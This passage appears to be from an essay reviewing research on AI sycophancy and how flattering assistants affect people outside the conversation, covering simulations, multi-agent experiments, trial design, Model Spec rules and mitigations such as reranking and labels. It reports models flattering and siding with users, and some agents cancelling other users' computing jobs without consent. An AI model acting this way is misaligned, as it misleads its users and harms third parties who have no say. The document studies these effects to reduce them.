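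The published averages also combine students who consulted the AI with those who didn't. In the same classroom, 11 of the 20 students consulted the affirming counselor. Tamai and Dan could bar the other nine from the AI, run the class many times with and without a counselor for the 11, and see whether the nine fare worse when their classmates have one.

Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, used language models to simulate people in 50,000 group discussions of controversial statements, for example that parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Over several rounds, each simulated person rated a statement on a five-point scale, heard another person's view and, in most versions, an assistant's view too. The researchers told the assistant to agree, disagree or stay neutral, and varied the information it had about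 the person. Some groups had four similar people, and others had seven more varied ones.

Assistants that disagreed moved the average rating more than assistants that agreed. A disagreeing assistant that had information about the person's profile, such as their religion, moved the average in mixed groups by 0.21 points. A neutral assistant without this information moved it by 0.07 points in mixed groups. It moved the average more in like-minded groups, by 0.12 points, apparently because it pulled people in them back from extreme positions.

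The main measure can't detect private validation, so this result doesn't show that sycophancy has little effect on groups. If two people move from ratings of 2 and 4 to 1 and 5, their average is still 3. The simulation also did not measure how certain people were, and had no separate results for non-users. The findings for individual statements depended heavily on which model played the people, with correlations of only 0.3 to 0.4 between models.

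Researchers can use simulated people to work out what follows from a set of assumptions and which assumptions matter most. For instance, Tamai and Dan's results depend on whether talking to an AI relieves more stress than talking to a friend, a difference researchers could measure in real students. But simulations can't show how large an effect is in a real classroom, or that people who don't use AI have picked up its vocabulary.

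### One agent each or one for everyone

Some assistants now act for their users instead of only advising them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when several people's AI agents share a scarce resource. It compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message one another.

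| Task | Measure of success | One agent per user | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, relative to the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Merging code before a deadline | Value of merged work, relative to the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Fitting urgent patients into a full clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

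In the remaining task, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request. The single agent honored it about twice as often as the teams did.

These results concern AI agents in general, not flattery. The teams often failed because agents didn't act or acted too soon. In the computing task, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, an agent often placed the order before it read the message containing the request.

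Agents did sometimes harm other users directly. GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other people's computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. In the clinic, Opus 5 often protected existing appointments too much, giving urgent patients a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Clearer instructions raised its success there to 95.3%, higher than the single agent's, so giving each user an agent doesn't have to make the group worse off.

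The results don't show what happens to someone who shares the budget without an agent. Paliskara and colleagues could test this by having one researcher in each team manage her jobs by hand. If they also varied how readily the other agents deferred to their users, they could find out whether sycophancy makes her worse off.

### How to measure an effect on non-users

A trial that compares people who have an AI assistant with people who don't will miss any effect that the users have on both groups. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, illustrates this problem using the example of a badly ventilated apartment building full of heavy smokers. If one resident quits, her health may improve only a little because she still breathes everyone else's smoke. To learn how smoking affects the residents as a group, researchers would have to compare the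 building with one where everyone quits.

Researchers could randomly assign teams a high or low share of AI users, then randomly choose who in each team gets an AI assistant. The spillover on non-users is their average outcome in high-share teams minus their average outcome in low-share teams.

Suppose a city has 40 teams of ten people. In each of 20 teams, two people get an AI assistant, and in each of the other 20, eight people do. A month later, everyone reviews a set of plans with planted flaws without using AI. The table shows invented results for the share of flaws they catch.

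| | Teams with two users | Teams with eight users |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 58% | 50% |
| Non-users | 60% | 52% |

Non-users do 8 points worse at catching flaws when most of their colleagues have an assistant. Perhaps they have got used to confident memos or stopped arguing with colleagues who always seem sure. An ordinary trial would suggest that the assistant does little harm, because users do only 2 points worse than non-users in the same kind of team.

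This would be an effect of AI use in general. To isolate sycophancy, the researchers could give eight people in every team an assistant and randomly assign each team either flattering assistants or frank ones. Any consistent difference between non-users in the two kinds of team would then come from the flattery their colleagues receive.

Such a trial would have to be large. Non-users in the same team tend to resemble one another, so the formula for the effective number of opinions applies to them too. If their results correlate at 0.1, the 160 non-users in the low-share teams count as about 94 independent people, and the 40 in the high-share teams as about 36. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a large difference, of roughly 0.55 standard deviations.

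Real effects may be much smaller. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot covertly argued against its users' opinions on universal basic income for eight weeks and shifted them by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations. Both figures measure the effect of persuasion on users, not the effect of flattery on the people around them, but they give a sense of scale. Detecting a spillover of 0.36 would take about 90 teams like those in the example, and detecting one of 0.034 would take more than 10,000.

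### An indirect effect on social media

A field experiment on the social network X shows that researchers can measure effects on people who don't receive a treatment themselves. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) studied 73,136 users in Nigeria who had engaged with ethnic hate. The researchers grouped users who often mentioned one another and randomly chose which groups would be eligible to see videos of celebrities promoting tolerance. They then reversed the assignment of a random 18% of individuals, so even the chosen groups included people who wouldn't get the videos.

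Hate posts fell by 2.5% among the users assigned to the videos. Untreated users with many treated neighbors posted as much hate as those with few, so the researchers found no spillover in hate posts. Participants had little chance to influence each other, since only about 3% of the accounts they reposted belonged to other participants.

Jahani and colleagues also looked at 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts participants had often shared. Accounts with a larger treated share of their audience lost more of the people who had previously reposted their hate posts, even among people who were not in the experiment. Among people outside the experiment, this loss rose by 4.5% for each extra percentage point of treated audience. There was weaker evidence that these people also made fewer hate reposts (p = 0.075).

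The researchers suspect that X showed these accounts' posts to fewer people once treated users stopped sharing them. Office memos have no such ranking system, so the size of the effect on X doesn't predict its size in an office. But the experiment does suggest that a trial in Marta's city should measure effects on the people who depend most on what AI users write, such as the director and the tenants, because colleagues who rarely read one another's work may show no effect.

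### What such trials can miss

Felton says that trials on whole groups could help to study widespread access to generative AI, but he also describes their weaknesses, including that groups can influence one another. If a team with eight AI users sends its memos to a team with two, both teams are partly exposed and the measured difference between them shrinks.

People also don't always stick to their assignment. In one social media trial that Felton cites, only about a third of the other members of participants' groups quit as asked. This would be a serious problem with AI, because anyone in the city could open a free chatbot on their phone.

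A trial within one city can't measure changes that affect everyone. If employers across the country stop reading cover letters because of AI, applicants in every group are affected equally. Taking an assistant away for a month also doesn't recreate conditions before people used it, because someone who has drafted with AI for three years may keep the same habits, and so may the colleagues who read those drafts.

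### Experiments with AI assistants so far

No published experiment appears to have randomized the share of AI users across teams and then compared the non-users. The closest is a trial reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly gave half of 7,137 workers at 66 large companies access to Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into office software. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email.

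Dillon and colleagues found few meaningful differences in Copilot's effects based on how many of a worker's close coworkers had access. But the typical worker had only one close coworker with access, about 12% of their team, so there was little opportunity for spillover. The researchers also measured how people spent their time and did not see what they wrote. Any spillover would also distort the main result. For example, if Copilot users sent longer emails, colleagues without it would spend more time reading, and the time Copilot saved its users would look larger than it was.

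An older experiment with pairs did find an effect on a non-user. In *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), one person in an online political conversation received AI suggestions for phrasing their messages in a more understanding way. The other person, who got no suggestions, rated the conversation more highly than people in ordinary chats did, though neither side's opinions shifted more. But the suggestions were meant to make the other person feel understood, whereas a sycophantic assistant would validate its own user.

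In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot with a strong opinion and then discussed the topic with a person who disagreed. That person was working with the researchers, so the experiment couldn't measure an effect on a genuine discussion partner. A similar experiment could measure how sycophancy affects the partner if it used an ordinary participant in that role and randomly assigned the chatbot to be flattering or frank.

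## What reduces the effect at each link

Marta's memo could have turned out better in several ways. The assistant could have mentioned tenants with day jobs, Marta could have asked a less leading question, the director could have learned from a label that AI had helped, or the city could have asked someone else about the plan. Experiments have tested some of these changes, but mostly on users and on readers who didn't know the writer.

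### Rules and tests for the model

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, OpenAI already wanted ChatGPT to be less sycophantic when it expanded the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, in early 2025. Putting that aim in writing did not stop the company from releasing a more flattering model within months, in the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw.

OpenAI introduced the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Two of the five values also concern non-users. Minimizing harm includes accounting for foreseeable consequences, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom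 America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it should leave the decision to them. The recipient benefits if the user calms down. But the passage is based on the user's likely regret, so it gives less protection to a recipient whom the user would be happy to hurt.

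The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier ranked instructions in a fixed order of authority: OpenAI's firm rules, then instructions from companies that build on its models, then the user's. A recipient's email pasted into the chat had no authority. This is sensible, since otherwise any stranger could give the assistant orders by email, but it means that recipients depend on OpenAI's rules to protect them. Mowshowitz finds the order fundamentally unchanged in the new version. Most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so a user who wants only encouragement may be able to get it by asking.

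OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and it used the same words in 2025. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured compliance with the Spec using 596 short prompts. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply against a note on what counted as compliance for that prompt. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5.3 Instant 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Some of the rise may have occurred because the Spec changed after the older models were trained.

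These scores cover the whole Spec and don't measure sycophancy separately. The tests cover 225 points with fewer than three prompts each, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. A model can comply with most of the Spec and still flatter its users, as ChatGPT-5.3 did in Klem and Peters' tests. A score on paired quarrels like the ones in those tests would be more useful for judging the effect on non-users.

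Developers can also try to train models not to flatter users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) lists several proposed techniques, including training on different examples, rewarding several goals at once and training with deliberately difficult prompts. Correcting human ratings alone would probably not be enough, because Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in their small models was present before any training on preferences.

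Franker models might also help the other people in a user's disputes. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, users were more willing to make amends after critical advice than after flattering advice, though the researchers questioned only the users.

### Choosing a less distorted draft

Röttger and colleagues tested two ways to stop AI assistance from making writers seem more extreme, using 769 new writers and 2,543 readers. Each writer listed reasons for their views on three political proposals and got three AI paragraphs: one from an ordinary assistant, one from an assistant with an extra instruction, and one that a program picked from several drafts.

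With the ordinary assistant, readers rated the writers 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale than when they read the writers' own paragraphs. With an extra 113-word instruction that explained this problem and asked the model to preserve the writer's position, the difference was 6.2 points, an improvement that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Picking among drafts, which the researchers call reranking, worked better. It used two reward models trained on readers' ratings from the main study:

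1. From the writer's bullet points, the first reward model predicted what position readers would see in a paragraph by the writer, from 0 (fully against the proposal) to 100 (fully for it).
2. The assistant wrote ten drafts.
3. The second reward model predicted what position readers would see in each draft.
4. The program compared each draft's distance from the neutral point, 50, with the writer's distance, and picked the draft with the smallest penalty.

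If s is the draft's predicted position and t the writer's, the difference is

δ = |s − 50| − |t − 50|

A draft that is too extreme gets a penalty of 0.688 × δ, and one that is too mild gets 0.448 × |δ|. The weights reflect how many writers in the main study objected to each kind of distortion. Suppose the writer's predicted position is 70, which is 20 points from neutral, and there are four drafts:

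| Draft | Predicted position | Distance from 50 | δ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 35 | +15 | 10.3 |
| B | 76 | 26 | +6 | 4.1 |
| C | 63 | 13 | −7 | 3.1 |
| D | 52 | 2 | −18 | 8.1 |

The program picks draft C, although B is slightly closer to the writer's position, because writers minded seeming too extreme more than seeming too mild. The formula doesn't account for which side a draft is on, so a draft at 30 would get no penalty even though it argues against the proposal. That should rarely matter, since the assistant has the writer's reasons.

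Reranking cut the rise in perceived extremity to 3.4 points, less than half the rise with the ordinary assistant. But writers also preferred the AI's version to their own less often, in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. This is probably because readers tend to see extreme writers as confident and clear too, so picking milder drafts also removed qualities that writers liked. The boosts to the writer's apparent confidence and clarity each shrank by 27%, and the boost to apparent knowledge shrank by 17%.

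Reranking gave readers a less exaggerated picture of the writers' opinions. The fall in acceptance may even help readers, because a writer who rejects the AI's paragraph can send their own. If all writers send the AI's version only when they prefer it, and those versions distort by the average amount, the average rise in extremity across everything readers receive is roughly 4.4 points with the ordinary assistant (0.589 × 7.4) and 1.7 points with reranking (0.488 × 3.4). But writers could also switch to a competitor's assistant that makes them sound more certain.

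The researchers did not test whether readers trusted the reranked paragraphs less or found them less persuasive. The method also needs readers' ratings to learn from, and ratings of political paragraphs may not apply to office memos. The experiment didn't vary flattery, so while it shows how to reduce one effect of AI assistance, it doesn't show whether the same method would make an assistant less sycophantic.

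### Warnings and better questions

Warning users is easier than changing the model, but it had little effect in another of Röttger and colleagues' experiments. Most of the 669 writers had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own. The message named changes writers tend to welcome (such as clearer prose), changes they tend to dislike (such as seeming more extreme), or both. The rest saw no message. They edited 23.1% of the paragraphs and preferred the AI's version 57.8% of the time, and none of the warnings detectably changed either figure.

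One pop-up is too little evidence for the researchers' conclusion that measures aimed at users can't stop unwelcome distortions from spreading. Each group had fewer than 200 writers, so the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points. The message also described only what AI tends to do in general. A warning that showed writers which sentence in their own paragraph had gone too far might work better. Readers didn't rate these paragraphs, but the warnings left the text almost unchanged, so readers can't have benefited much.

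Some users have found their own remedies for sycophancy. Noshin and colleagues studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on Reddit's r/ChatGPT between July and December 2025. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce flattery. Users told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, asked "What am I overlooking?" or removed any hint of the answer they wanted. Anthropic advises users to choose neutral wording, check other sources, start a new conversation and talk to someone they trust. OpenAI recommends custom instructions.

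These are reports from users, not tests, and a user who has asked for harsh criticism may mistake a harsher tone for a better answer. The 2-4-6 game offers indirect evidence on two of the remedies. Players did best when the assistant ignored their guess, less well when it picked examples that contradicted the guess, and worst with the default assistant. Keeping a guess from the assistant may therefore help more than asking for the opposing case, and both may help more than simply stating the guess. But the assistants in the game worked from the correct rule, and an ordinary assistant often doesn't have the right answer.

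Marta could apply this by asking what a city gains and loses from an evening helpline, without mentioning her plan. That might not be enough if the assistant remembers earlier chats in which she complained about staffing. The new Model Spec explains how a model should use past conversations and memories to work out what a user wants. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found more inappropriate agreement when models had a profile of the user. Marta also can't hide her opinion when she asks for a memo that argues for it.

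Deciding before consulting the assistant doesn't guarantee a better decision either. The executives who used ChatGPT to predict Nvidia's share price had made a private forecast first, yet their second forecast was worse. But a note written beforehand can help someone else question the result. If Marta had written down her worry about evening callers before the chat, the director could have asked why it wasn't in the memo.

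### Labels on AI-assisted text

A label could at least tell the director that an assistant had helped. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, tested how this information changes readers' opinion of a writer. In their study, 261 Japanese participants read texts such as thank-you letters, news articles and diary entries. They rated the author, were told that AI had written or edited between 0% and 100% of the text, and rated the author again. GPT-4o had in fact written every text, so real differences in the writing can't explain the changes in ratings.

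Across 990 evaluations, readers found writers less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable as the stated AI share of the text rose, and were less interested in future contact with them. Ratings of trust, caring and likability fell most for personal messages. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology letter after learning that AI had contributed 10% of it. Readers who knew more about AI were more forgiving, and many comments described limited help as acceptable.

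Nakano and colleagues' estimates imply that AI use lowered perceived competence in persuasive and interpersonal writing, but by less than in descriptive writing. Their paper describes this smaller drop as AI use having "boosted perceived competence". Participants gave a second rating straight after the disclosure, which may have made them feel that they ought to change their answers. A label that people see before they start reading could have a weaker effect.

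The study used fictitious authors, so it can't show whether disclosure made readers' judgments more accurate. Disclosure may not help them much. Suppose Marta and a colleague both send the director confident memos labeled "AI-assisted". The colleague spent a month studying call records and used AI to fix her grammar, while Marta's confidence came from a chat. The director needs to know which of them has good reasons to be sure, but the label is the same on both memos. If he trusts both memos less, he is too hard on the colleague, and if he ignores the label, he may trust Marta too much.

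Writers also have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, readers thought far less of the sender, Alex, when they learned that AI had written the whole email than when they were told nothing about how it was written. Voluntary labels would therefore mostly penalize honest writers. If labels were compulsory, writers who ignored the rule would still benefit unless someone could check whether they had used AI.

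Nakano and colleagues suggest disclosing what the AI did, such as correcting the grammar or producing the first draft, instead of how much it wrote. The director could then distinguish the two memos better, but he still wouldn't know what the assistant had left out. The researchers also didn't test whether readers penalize this kind of disclosure less.

### Checks inside an organization

The city could protect its tenants without changing anyone's AI assistant, though the following checks are supported more by reasoning than by experiments with AI users.

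Organizations can help limit the effect by collecting people's judgments of a plan before they discuss it or read an AI-drafted memo about it. Reviewers who all start from the same memo are likely to share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the plan is sound.

Another way to reduce the effect is to ask for a review by someone who hasn't seen the AI's draft. Röttger and colleagues call human review "at best a weak safeguard" because the writers in their study approved text that misrepresented them, but those writers had the AI's paragraph in front of them. A reviewer who reads the draft first might merely react to it, as the writers in Bhat and colleagues' study reacted to suggestions, although neither study tested reviewers.

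Before sharing Marta's memo, the director could give a colleague the call records and ask what the city would lose by closing the evening line. If the colleague lists tenants with day jobs and the memo doesn't mention them, he can ask Marta about them. The colleague should write her list without an AI assistant, or it may have the same gaps as the memo. This takes time, so it makes most sense for decisions that could seriously hurt people who have no say in them.

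The city could also keep the prompts behind important decisions. In the humanities grants case, anyone who read the prompt could see much of the problem in the words "relate at all to DEI". The director could reuse Marta's prompt to ask the same assistant about a plan to keep the evening shift. If the assistant called both plans thoughtful, he could disregard its opinion of either.

The court cases show that records help people establish what happened once the harm is done, but they don't show that keeping prompts prevents harm. Employees might ask better questions if they knew a colleague could read them, but they might also move to private accounts or delete the chat, as Krafton's chief executive did. Keeping records of personal conversations would also raise privacy problems, so this remedy suits official decisions better than quarrels.

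### Who has a reason to act

The user usually chooses the assistant and rates its replies, so if it pleases Marta but inconveniences her tenants, the developer hears from her rather than from them. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality, and companies seldom remove one voluntarily if their customers like the product as it is. Röttger and colleagues expect developers to have little incentive to make writing assistants less distorting unless they can do so without losing the qualities users want.

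How much flattery users want is uncertain. Most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison chose the flattering assistant, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not want extra flattery. Noshin and colleagues classed about 10% of the Reddit discussion they studied as positive about sycophancy or related behavior and 9.5% as negative. Supporters described the comfort it gave during trauma or isolation. Critics worried that ChatGPT validated harmful ideas or justified cutting off friends who were trying to help, and some had switched to a competitor.

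The near tie on Reddit is weak evidence about users in general, because people who post about flattery probably have unusually strong feelings about it. The researchers also estimated the shares with lists of positive and negative words, so a complaint that ChatGPT calls every question "beautiful" could count as positive.

Complaints give developers some reason to reduce flattery, but perhaps not the kind that matters most to non-users. Many Reddit users objected to gushing opening lines. A developer could remove those and leave the assistant just as ready to take the user's side. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the side the assistant took affected participants' willingness to make amends, but its tone did not.

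Employers have a stronger interest in frank advice because they pay for the assistant and bear some of the harm when an employee makes a bad decision. Courts have also held organizations responsible for decisions made with AI. OpenAI's order of authority lets a company that builds its own tool on a model give instructions that take priority over its employees', such as an instruction to always list who might lose from a plan. But an instruction alone may not be enough, as the failed attempt to preserve writers' political positions suggests.

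In a private quarrel, there is no employer to insist on this. The sister left off a guest list doesn't choose the assistant, pay for it or rate its advice. A developer could give her some influence by asking some raters to judge advice about a quarrel from the absent person's position, much as the reward models used for reranking learned from readers' ratings instead of writers'. Users might like the resulting assistant less, just as writers liked the reranked paragraphs less, so the developer would need a reason to build it anyway.
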